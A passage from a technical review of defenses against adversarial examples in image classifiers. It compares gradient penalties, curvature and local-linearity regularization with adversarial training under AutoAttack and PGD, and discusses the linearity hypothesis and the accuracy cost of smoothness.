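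The third attack, FAB, looks for the closest adversarial example using the gradients of the scores. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests shows why defenses should be tested with several attacks. Its clean accuracy was 81.3%. The first attack reduced this only to 79.7%, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss was zero at almost every pixel. The full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.2%.

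Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 networks without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight.

### Which smoothness methods have faced a re-test?

Croce and Hein's collection includes several networks whose training shapes their derivatives. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

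| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy originally reported | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JARN, which makes gradients resemble images | 93.8% | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| Curvature penalty | 83.1% | 41.4% | 38.5% |
| Local linearity penalty | 86.3% | 52.8% | 52.8% |
| PGD adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.0% |

*Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) proposes JARN, which passes the input gradient through a small network and trains the classifier so that a second network cannot distinguish the result from a real image. This controls the gradient's appearance but not its size. JARN's small gain disappeared almost entirely under AutoAttack. The two PGD-like attacks left accuracies of 2.1% and 0.5%, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 71.4%. JARN's gradients were therefore very useful to an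 attacker, and the original test had been too weak.

The curvature and local linearity penalties restrict how much the gradient changes near an image. Their gains held up under strong attacks at least as well as those of adversarial training.

None of the networks in this collection was a Parseval network or used a plain penalty on the norm of the input gradient or the Jacobian. The evidence on these methods is weaker:

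- For Parseval training, Lassance's PGD test left almost no robustness. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also describe a rival defense, named deep defense, that did better than Parseval training on three datasets, but that comparison came from the rival's own designers.
- For the input-gradient penalty, Yu and colleagues found almost no robustness on CIFAR-10 while promoting a rival penalty, and Finlay and Oberman found much more in tests of their own version. The two teams used different penalties, strengths and networks.
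- For the Jacobian penalty, the tests by Jakubovitz and Giryes and by Hoffman and colleagues were evaluations of their own methods and predate AutoAttack.

### An L1 penalty on ImageNet

The strongest evidence for a gradient penalty comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. They trained Swin-B, a vision transformer, on unmodified ImageNet images with the objective

0.8 · loss + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓ loss‖₁.

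Here ε is 4/255, the most the attacker can change each pixel value, and σ is 0.225, the standard deviation used to rescale the images for the network. The ratio ε/σ is the attacker's limit after rescaling. Multiplying this ratio by the L1 norm of the gradient gives the estimated rise in loss under the worst attack, by the dual-norm formula. The objective gives this estimated rise 1.5 times the weight of the clean loss.

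Training started from an ordinary pretrained network and lasted 100 passes through the data. For comparison, the team also trained an ordinary pretrained network of the same architecture on adversarial examples from three-step PGD.

| Swin-B training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
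| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalized network reached 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy at 4/255. It also had slightly higher clean accuracy and took about 63% as much computing time per batch. The gap in robust accuracy was under half a point at 1/255, although adversarial training might have done better there if it had used perturbations of that size. Under 100-step PGD with limits of up to 32/255, the gap grew but stayed below 10 points. Raising the penalty weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowering the loss weight to match increased robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

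Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also worked through Carlini and colleagues' checklist. Accuracy was 63.6% on examples transferred from the adversarially trained network, 54% under direct 100-step PGD and 51.6% under AutoAttack, so direct attacks were stronger than transferred ones, as they should be. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks fooled the network on only another 0.02% of images, and accuracy fell smoothly toward zero as the limit on perturbation size grew.

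The same team found that a network trained only on FGSM examples failed badly under a stronger attack. After 57 passes, it classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but 9.8% under 100-step PGD. Carlini and colleagues explain that weak adversarial training can produce a network with misleading gradients, which make a one-step attack fail. The gradient penalty did not cause such a sharp drop in accuracy, even though it also relies on a first-order approximation.

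The designers made these measurements themselves, using standard attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) argues that convincing claims need a strong attack built for the specific defense. AutoAttack's alternative loss already accounts for this penalty's most obvious weakness, a vanishing cross-entropy gradient, so a large hidden failure seems unlikely. An attack designed against the penalty might still lower the 51.6% somewhat.

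### What robust gradients look like

Adversarial training greatly shrinks the input gradient without penalizing it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared publicly available networks on 10,000 ImageNet images, using AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average L1 norm of the input gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.35% | 0% | 3,013 |
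| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 63.99% | 34.96% | 56.8 |
| Swin-B | Ordinary | 84.84% | 0% | 3,892 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 76.86% | 56.16% | 37.42 |
| Swin-L | Ordinary | 86.13% | 0% | 2,408 |
| Swin-L | Adversarial | 78.53% | 59.56% | 33.7 |

Swin-B's gradient is about 100 times smaller after adversarial training. In the adversarially trained model, the gradient averaged 11 on images where a ten-step PGD attack failed and 76 on images where it succeeded.

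A small gradient at a single image is nevertheless poor evidence of robustness. Ten-step PGD failed to fool the ordinary ResNet-50 on 0.25% of images. The gradient at those images averaged 0.03, compared with 3,021 at the others, but AutoAttack fooled the network on every image that PGD had failed on. The network was probably so confident about these images that its gradient had almost vanished, as in defensive distillation.

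The gradients of robust networks also follow the edges in an image, while those of ordinary networks are concentrated in flat regions. To test whether this alignment alone improves robustness, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align the gradients of its class scores with image edges, without penalizing the size of the gradients. The network reached 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 76.8% clean accuracy.

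This result is surprising after JARN's failure, since both methods shape the gradient's appearance. Small differences in the objective evidently affect robustness. When the team aligned only the absolute values of the gradient with the edges, the network learned gradients that looked right in absolute value but whose signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel, and it was not robust.

### Why earlier penalties did worse

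Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' objective closely resembles those of Ross and Doshi-Velez and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, but it worked much better. They suspected that the activation function explained the difference. ReLU's slope changes suddenly at zero, while transformers usually use GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape.

They took a pretrained ResNet-50 and made copies in which a smooth function, GELU or SiLU, replaced ReLU. This ruined the network's accuracy, so they first retrained every version, including the original ReLU one, for three passes over the training data. They then trained each version for 50 passes, once with the gradient penalty and once with three-step adversarial training.

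| ResNet-50 training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| Adversarial training | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| Adversarial training | GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| Adversarial training | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

The penalty came within 2.6 points of adversarial training with GELU but failed on both clean and attacked images with ReLU. Changing from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points under the penalty but by only one point under adversarial training. The proposed explanation is that double backpropagation differentiates the gradient, which jumps wherever a ReLU switches on or off.

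The ReLU network failed at the penalty strength needed to match adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman's weaker L2 penalties had not caused such a collapse in a ReLU ResNet-50, but they gave little robustness at 8/255. Even smooth networks collapsed at high penalty strengths if training began with too high a learning rate or used an optimizer that did not adapt its step size for each weight. Some earlier disappointing results may therefore reflect training difficulties more than a limit of gradient penalties.

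The team found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A smaller network with the gradient penalty had a clean accuracy of 77.7% and a robust accuracy of 39.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 69.8% and 42.1% for adversarial training. But the adversarial training baseline was weak. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had reached 87.1% and 44.0% in Croce and Hein's tests, so the penalty does not always give higher clean accuracy than adversarial training.

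### The standing of adversarial training

Croce and Hein found in 2020 that the most robust networks relied on variations of adversarial training. The best one on CIFAR-10, which also used extra training data, reached 59.5% accuracy under attack with perturbations of up to 8/255. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained network they tested reached 27.6% at 4/255. In 2024, the adversarially trained Swin-L in Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' comparison reached 59.6% at the same limit.

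Adding a gradient penalty to adversarial training barely improved robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took an adversarially trained Swin-B and trained it for one more pass over the data, with the gradient penalty applied at adversarial images. Robust accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training alone.

*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses AutoAttack because it was still a standard test. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) proposes a penalty that smooths a network with less computation by avoiding input gradients. With standard optimizer settings, the penalty improved robustness but lowered test accuracy by 1–2%.

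Penalties and adversarial training also have similar effects on the gradient. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) compares adversarial training with a penalty on total variation, a measure of how much a function changes across its inputs. Both made the network more robust and concentrated its gradient on fewer pixels. On a scale from 0 (all pixels have equally large derivatives) to 1 (only one pixel has a nonzero derivative), the gradient scored 0.22 with the penalty and 0.20 with adversarial training. Ordinary training gave about 0.12, with or without weight decay.

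## Did the penalties change local linearity or only shrink gradients?

Strong attacks measure how robust a network is, but they don't explain why. A penalized network may have become flatter throughout the region that an attacker can reach, or only at the images where training measured its gradient. Near an input x, the loss after a small change r is roughly

loss(x) + ∇ₓ loss · r + ½ rᵀHr,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. After the loss at x comes the slope term, the straight-line prediction that FGSM relies on. The last term is the curvature term, which grows with the square of the distance.

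Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, calculate how far an attacker must move when both terms matter. Let c be the rise in loss that changes the prediction, s the L2 norm of the input gradient, and ν the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in the most curved direction. If the approximation holds, the shortest successful change has a length of at least

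(s/ν)(√(1 + 2νc/s²) − 1),

and exactly this length if the gradient points in the most curved direction. The following table uses c = 0.6.

| Slope s | Curvature ν | Distance from the slope alone | Distance with curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 1.00 |

At a curvature of 10, making the slope ten times smaller increases the distance by less than a third. Even a slope of zero would give a distance of only 0.35. A gradient penalty can therefore achieve little if the curvature stays high.

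### Which terms the penalties lower

Double backpropagation lowers the slope term at the training images and puts no direct limit on H. The effect of a Jacobian penalty is less obvious, because the loss has two sources of curvature. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, separate them with the chain rule while analyzing a method that stops classifiers from relying on misleading cues. In the notation used earlier for the input gradient,

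H = JᵀSJ + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)Hₖ,

where S is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores, and Hₖ is the Hessian of the score of class k.

The first part of the curvature comes from the softmax and exists even if the scores are perfectly linear. If a two-class linear classifier has a score difference with a slope of 10 and gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, its loss has a slope of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and a curvature of 0.9 × 0.1 × 10² = 9. A Jacobian penalty lowers this part, which is quadratic in J, so halving the slope of the score difference at the same probability reduces the curvature to a quarter.

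The second part measures the curvature of the scores, and neither penalty acts on it directly. Its weights pₖ − yₖ shrink as the network becomes confident, so the loss can appear almost linear near an image even when the scores curve sharply.

A Lipschitz bound keeps the slope of each score at or below some L everywhere. The scores can still bend, but a flat region can't be followed by one steeper than L, and a straight-line prediction of a score is wrong by at most 2L times the length of the change to the input. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also bounds the curvature. If every layer has a gain of at most 1, the curvature of the whole network is at most the sum of the layers' curvature bounds. Training can lower this sum to obtain larger certified radii.

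### Smaller gradients with the same boundary

A smaller gradient does not always mean a more distant decision boundary, even in a network without curvature. The table shows four linear two-class classifiers. The slope is the L2 norm of the margin's gradient.

| Classifier | Margin | Slope of the margin | Distance to the boundary | Norm of the loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.036 |
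| All scores halved | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.12 |
| All scores multiplied by five | 20 | 10 | 2 | 0.00000002 |
| Slope halved, same margin | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.018 |

Rescaling the scores changes the Jacobian and the loss gradient in opposite directions but does not move the decision boundary. The boundary moves farther from the input only when the margin grows relative to its slope, as in the last row.

Finlay and Oberman combine margin, slope and departure from linearity in one condition. No change of size ε can alter the prediction if

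margin − ω(ε) ≥ ε · slope,

where ω(ε) is the most by which the straight-line prediction can underestimate the loss of margin within that distance. For the classifier in the last row, the condition holds at ε = 2 as long as ω(2) is at most 2. A gradient penalty reduces the right-hand side, but the condition can still fail if ω is large.

### Do the penalties only work near the training images?

ReLU networks show how a small gradient can be misleading. Within each region where the same units are active, the scores are exactly linear, and at the border of a region the slope jumps. Suppose that at distance t from an image, in some direction, the margin is

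4 − 0.5t − 20 · max(0, t − 0.1).

At the image, the margin falls with a slope of 0.5, so a linear estimate puts the boundary at a distance of 8. But a unit switches on at t = 0.1 and the slope becomes 20.5, so the margin reaches zero at t = 0.29. The unit's weight of 20 does not affect the gradient at the image, so a gradient penalty there cannot reduce that weight. Penalizing the exact curvature of the scores at the image would not help either, because the second derivative there is zero.

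*L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (Seck, Loosli and Canu, 2019) cites a general form of this objection from Papernot and colleagues' 2016 paper on defensive distillation. Limiting the network's response to infinitesimal changes, as double backpropagation does, constrains the network only very near the training examples, but attackers can make larger changes.

Seck and colleagues penalized the L1 norm of the gradient of every output. On MNIST, they attacked three small networks with FGSM changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 50 roughly doubled robust accuracy in each network, but only to 45%, 6% and 30%. They concluded that the penalty helps but is not enough.

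They then combined the penalty with FGSM training and applied it at both the original and adversarial images. This raised robust accuracy from 95.7% to 97.6% in one network and from 95.5% to 96.6% in another, but lowered it from 98.7% to 97.8% in the third. A small gradient at both images does not rule out a steep stretch between them. A single-step FGSM attack would probably miss such a stretch, so these results hardly test the objection.

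Finlay and Oberman measured the departure from linearity directly. They estimated ω from samples, using the highest wrong output minus the correct output in place of the loss. The last column below divides the error at an L2 distance of 1 by the average gradient. If a penalty only scaled down the outputs, the gradient and the error would fall by the same factor and this ratio would not change.

| Network | Average gradient | Error ω at 0.5 | Error ω at 1 | Error at 1 divided by gradient |
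|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 3.05 | 1.80 | 3.13 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10, weak gradient penalty | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, strong gradient penalty | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 8/255 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 1.12 | 0.017 | 0.067 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet, strong gradient penalty | 0.27 | 0.0034 | 0.021 | 0.08 |

On CIFAR-10, the strong penalty made the network about as linear as adversarial training did. The weak penalty had a similar effect up to a distance of 0.5, but had little effect on the ratio of linearization error to gradient size at a distance of 1. On ImageNet, the error fell only about as much as the gradient, so the penalized network was no more linear relative to its slope. The ratio is a rough measure because it compares an estimate of the largest error with an average gradient.

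Finlay and Oberman's penalty compares the loss at two points instead of using the exact gradient, so it partly penalizes the error of the linear approximation. But the two points are only 0.01 apart, so this doesn't directly explain why the network stayed close to linear fifty to a hundred times farther out. One likely reason is that the network uses the same weights for all training images. A unit with large weights that is off at one image is on at others, where the penalty shrinks those weights.

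The objection is therefore correct about what the penalty constrains, but the effect can spread further than the objection implies. As further evidence, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a vision transformer with a gradient penalty on unmodified images, and it resisted AutoAttack at 4/255 almost as well as an adversarially trained one. This spread is not guaranteed, since the same penalty failed on a ReLU network.

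### Penalizing curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first measured how adversarial training changes the Hessian. They continued training ordinary ResNet-18 networks on DeepFool examples and computed the eigenvalues at 100 test images. The curvature fell sharply on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. To test whether the lower curvature caused the robustness or merely accompanied it, they designed a penalty called CURE (curvature regularization), which lowers the curvature without training on the loss of adversarial examples.

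Ideally, the penalty would be the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. This equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions z, and the change in the gradient over a small step approximates Hz. Most eigenvalues are close to zero, though, so random directions would waste much of the computation. The input gradient tends to point in a direction of high curvature. Its cosine with the most curved direction averaged 0.43 in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 0.90 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. CURE therefore uses only one direction, the signs of the input gradient rescaled to length 1, and minimizes

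loss + γ‖∇ₓ loss(x + hz) − ∇ₓ loss(x)‖².

Each training step computes the gradient at x and again after moving the image a distance h along z, then penalizes the difference between the two gradients. Because the two points are a finite distance apart, a ReLU that switches on between them can affect the penalty.

For CIFAR-10, the team increased the step size h to 1.5 over the first five of 20 passes through the data. They state that pixel values ran from 0 to 255, but on that scale the step would change each value by only about a fortieth of a brightness level. On a scale from 0 to 1, the step would be nearly as large as an attack of 8/255, which would fit better with their aim of measuring curvature over the region an attacker can reach.

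The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide residual network | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| Wide residual network | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

This robustness is 7.4 points lower than that of adversarial training for one network and 4.4 points lower for the other, though Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe it as on par. They suggest that adversarial training may have higher-order effects that a second-order penalty misses, or that their settings were not the best.

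The gains do not seem to come from gradient masking. PGD with 100 steps lowered the wide network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients was weaker, leaving 44.5%, so the gradients were useful to the attacker. Most of the gain also remained under AutoAttack. Lowering the curvature thus produced most of the robustness of adversarial training. This is good evidence that lower curvature is part of the cause of the robustness, although the penalty may have changed other properties too.

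### Penalizing any departure from a straight line

The Hessian describes how the loss bends at one point, but a network can also deviate from its straight-line approximation in more complicated ways. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the largest deviation anywhere within the attacker's limit ε:

γ(ε, x) = max |loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ·∇ₓ loss(x)|,

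where the maximum runs over all allowed changes δ. The loss after any allowed change can differ from the loss at x by at most the slope term plus γ. Their method, local linearity regularization (LLR), penalizes both:

loss + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*·∇ₓ loss(x)|,

where δ* is the change with the largest deviation.

Training starts from a random change within the limit and takes several gradient steps to increase the deviation. It then updates the weights to reduce the loss and the two penalties at the change it has found. This search resembles the one in adversarial training, but it looks for the largest deviation from the straight line instead of the highest loss.

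Qin and colleagues compared LLR with other methods, including TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They used the same wide residual network with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. They ran two attacks, each taking 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points. The weaker attack raised whichever wrong score was currently highest, and the stronger one targeted each wrong class in turn.

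| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, weaker attack | Robust accuracy, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.1% | 54.0% | 48.8% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 47.3% | 45.4% |
| LLR without the slope term | 84.8% | 50.4% | 49.4% |
| LLR | 86.8% | 53.0% | 51.1% |

LLR was the most robust under the stronger attack. Adversarial training looked better under the weaker one, but the stronger attack lowered its accuracy by more than five points, compared with about two for LLR. A larger LLR network reached 52.8%, which AutoAttack later confirmed.

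On ImageNet, LLR had a robust accuracy of 47.0% at 4/255 and a clean accuracy of 72.7%, compared with 39.7% and 69.2% for adversarial training. These accuracies come from tests on 1,000 images with the weaker attack. LLR needed two search steps per image instead of 30, so training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. At 16/255, LLR was no more robust than adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was almost 13 points lower.

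Penalizing only the departure from linearity gave 49.4% on CIFAR-10, slightly more than adversarial training. On ImageNet it gave 41.3%, and also penalizing the gradient's size raised that by almost six points. Most of the gain therefore came from making the loss more linear, with a smaller part from shrinking the gradient.

Networks are also more locally linear when adversarial training works than when it only masks gradients. When Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial examples from one or two PGD steps, the deviation from linearity, γ, was around 10, and the strongest attack reduced accuracy to zero. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%. Using 16 steps instead of four made almost no difference. LLR without the slope term reached 44.5% robust accuracy with two search steps but only 1.6% with one.

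*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalizes a similar deviation to prevent this collapse in adversarial training that uses little compute. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that low-curvature activation functions largely prevent another problem, in which robust accuracy on new images falls as adversarial training continues.

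### Why are robust networks more linear?

These findings seem to contradict the linearity hypothesis. Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, but making the loss more linear made networks more robust.

A linear function can be steep or shallow. In Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation, a linear score is vulnerable when its slope, summed over all the pixels, is large compared with the margin. If the slope is small enough, linearity helps, because the function cannot become steeper farther from the input.

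If the loss is nearly linear around a correctly classified image, it must also be fairly flat, because cross-entropy is never negative. This is why penalizing only the deviation from linearity can also shrink the gradient. Suppose the loss at an image is 0.1, and a linear approximation stays within 0.1 of the true loss for every change the attacker can make. No such change can raise the approximation by more than 0.2, because the opposite change would then lower it below −0.1, and the true loss there would be negative. The attacker can therefore raise the loss to at most 0.4, including the approximation error, and the prediction stays correct as long as the loss is below log 2, or about 0.69. This argument ignores the limits on pixel values. Qin and colleagues derive a related bound from a quadratic approximation.

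Ordinary networks are less linear than the hypothesis suggests. If the loss were exactly linear within the attacker's limit, FGSM would reach the maximum loss in one step, and PGD could not improve on it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the two attacks on CIFAR-10 at 4/255.

| ResNet-18 | Robust accuracy, FGSM | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial training | 61.0% | 56.9% |

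The ordinary network lost almost all its remaining accuracy when the attack recomputed the gradient at each step, so its gradient must change considerably within 4/255 of the image. The adversarially trained network was far more robust but behaved almost linearly, since one step worked nearly as well against it as 20. FGSM, which takes only one step, still fooled the ordinary network on most images, so the linear approximation at the image is useful to an attacker even where it is inaccurate.

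### Counting the linear pieces

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the hypothesis more directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Their algorithm finds every point on a straight line between two inputs where a unit in a ReLU network switches on or off. These points divide the line into pieces on which the network is exactly linear. They counted the pieces between images and FGSM examples that fooled the network, then divided by the distance between the two inputs.

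Many linear pieces separated each image from its adversarial example, so the network was not linear around the images. The FGSM direction also crossed more pieces than a random direction. In one set of tests on ordinary networks, the median ratio of the two counts was 1.36, although for about a quarter of the lines the FGSM direction crossed no more pieces than the random one.

Sotoudeh and Thakur concede that the hypothesis does not require a single linear piece, only a gradient that stays roughly constant from one piece to the next. They therefore compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the line and found an average difference of more than 250%. They conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis's basic assumption.

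The results rule out exact linearity and make it hard to defend the tangent as an accurate description of all the scores around an image. They are weaker evidence about the scores along the attack direction. A gradient that changes from (1, 0) to (1, 2.5) has changed by 250%, but the slope along the first coordinate is still 1, so a straight-line prediction in that direction would be exact. The scores that Goodfellow and colleagues plotted along the attack direction had nearly straight segments. The results are therefore consistent with the weaker claim that many small contributions add up along a direction the gradient reveals.

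In the same experiments, networks trained for robustness with PGD or with DiffAI, a method that trains on provable bounds on the outputs, had up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance than networks without robust training. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust or is only a side effect of robust training.

### The shape of the decision boundary

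Research in 2025 and 2026 has continued to link training, curvature and robustness, though not always robustness of the predicted class. *The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) penalizes the growth of higher-order derivatives with respect to the input. This made the function flatter around its inputs and its confidence more reliable on MNIST and a toy dataset. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which studies whether explanations of a prediction stay stable under attack, proves that ordinary gradient-based training can itself limit input curvature under certain assumptions. In *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026), stronger adversarial training lowered the curvature of a network's representations, but higher test accuracy did not predict lower curvature.

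Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the curvature of the boundary itself. They attacked each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images repeatedly, making each new change perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and found up to 50 directions in which the boundary was close. It usually stayed close between these directions, and the distance to it grew slowly and smoothly as they added more directions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples sit in tiny isolated pockets.

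The researchers also calculated how strongly the boundary curves in each direction at 50 of the images. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. The training method affected distance and curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. Curvature differed less between training methods in random directions than in directions found by an attack.

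Paiton and colleagues compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones and found that the latter had flatter decision boundaries. Rescaling the scores or increasing confidence cannot flatten the boundary, so adversarial training does more than shrink gradients. Measuring the boundary in networks trained with gradient or Jacobian penalties would show whether those penalties also flatten it.

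## What does smoothness cost in clean accuracy?

Making a network smoother around its inputs can lower its accuracy on unmodified images. The gradient penalty that made a vision transformer robust on ImageNet lowered its clean accuracy from 84% to 78%, but Parseval training slightly raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Researchers agree that a strong enough penalty lowers accuracy with current training methods, but they disagree about whether the loss is unavoidable.

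### Two points and a slope limit

Suppose the input is a single number, with an example of class A at 0 and one of class B at 0.2. Let g be the score of A minus the score of B, so a correct classifier has g(0) above zero and g(0.2) below zero. If the slope of g can't exceed L in magnitude, then g(0) and g(0.2) differ by at most 0.2L. This difference is the sum of the two examples' margins.

With L = 1, each example can have a margin of 0.1. Both predictions are correct, but the cross-entropy loss is 0.644 per example, only slightly below the 0.693 from giving each class a probability of 0.5. With L = 50, each margin can be 5 and the loss falls to 0.007.

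The slope limit causes mistakes here only because training minimizes the loss rather than the number of errors. Suppose nine training examples of class A lie at 0 and one example of class B lies at 0.2. The following table gives the margins that minimize the total loss. A negative margin means a wrong prediction.

| Slope limit L | Margin of the nine A examples | Margin of the B example | Accuracy |
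|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.22 | −2.02 | 90% |
| 10 | 2.57 | −0.57 | 90% |
| 20 | 3.28 | 0.72 | 100% |
| 50 | 6.11 | 3.89 | 100% |

When the slope is limited to less than about 14, the function with the lowest loss misclassifies the B example but has larger margins on the nine others. A function with a slope of 1 could classify all ten correctly, but minimizing cross-entropy does not produce it.

### Why a mild penalty can raise accuracy

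A network trained on few examples can fit chance features of its training set by bending sharply between neighboring points. A mild penalty discourages these bends but preserves the broader pattern. Varga and colleagues show this with a network trained on 100 noisy samples of the curve sin(5x). The best penalty strength reduced the squared error on new points tenfold. The strongest penalty raised the error to about 120 times its unpenalized value because it flattened the curve itself.

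They found similar gains in image classification. The Jacobian penalty in the table is the version that estimates the norm from one random combination of the scores.

| Training data | No gradient penalty | Input-gradient penalty | Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2,000 images | 96.99% | 97.56% | 97.59% |
| MNIST, 2,000 images, with dropout | 97.29% | 97.98% | 97.65% |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 images | 55.63% | 57.45% | 59.24% |
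| CIFAR-10, all 50,000 images | 93.71% | 94.14% | 93.74% |

The first three rows are averages over ten runs. The last row shows the best of seven penalty strengths with one run each, which biases the comparison in favor of the penalties. Still, the input-gradient penalty beat the unpenalized network at six of the seven strengths, whereas the Jacobian penalty did so at only one. On MNIST, the benefit shrank as the training set grew but was still visible with 20,000 images.

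When Varga and colleagues raised the weight of the input-gradient penalty on MNIST, accuracy rose gradually and then collapsed at a weight of about 20. Their best MNIST networks in other experiments used a weight of 50, so the point of collapse evidently depends on the setup. We can infer little about robustness from the accuracy gains at low weights, since these experiments included no attacks.

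### Penalties that don't switch off

The L1 weight penalty that Goodfellow and colleagues tried on MNIST kept a network from fitting its training set, partly because such a penalty still applies after the margins are large enough. A linear classifier with two classes shows how this differs from adversarial training. Let m be the margin of a training example. Adversarial training minimizes

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m)),

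while the weight penalty minimizes

log(1 + exp(−m)) + λ‖w‖₁.

Adversarial training and an L1 weight penalty both use the L1 norm of the weights, but adversarial training subtracts it from the margin inside the loss. If ε‖w‖₁ is 1, the attack adds 0.19 to the loss at a margin of 2 but less than 0.0001 at a margin of 10, where adversarial training barely shrinks the weights further. A weight penalty with λ = ε adds 1 at either margin.

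Their other objection, that a weight penalty overstates what an attacker can do, applies even more strongly to deep networks.

Adversarial training improved clean accuracy in these MNIST experiments. It lowered the test error of a maxout network from 0.94% to 0.84%, and that of a larger version from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% over five runs. But MNIST is an easy dataset, and the attacks were one-step. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a network that already struggles to fit its training data does worse with adversarial training.

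### Bounds that penalize bending

A penalty on the product of layer norms can also overestimate how much an attacker can change the network's output. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, argue that this overestimate, rather than a small Lipschitz constant itself, limits what networks trained with the penalty can learn.

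They first prove that if examples of different classes in a finite two-class dataset are more than a distance c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c classifies them all correctly, even after any change shorter than c/2. The function equals 1 at each example of the first class and −1 at each example of the second, and returns linearly to zero over a distance of c/2. On CIFAR-10, 95% of images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class in the L2 norm, which would allow a guarantee against changes of up to 2.29. The radii reported for the certified networks of 2025 and 2026 are mostly between 0.14 and 0.42.

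This function only memorizes the examples, and Huster and colleagues expect it to do poorly on new ones. They use it to show that the training data allows far stronger guarantees than current methods achieve.

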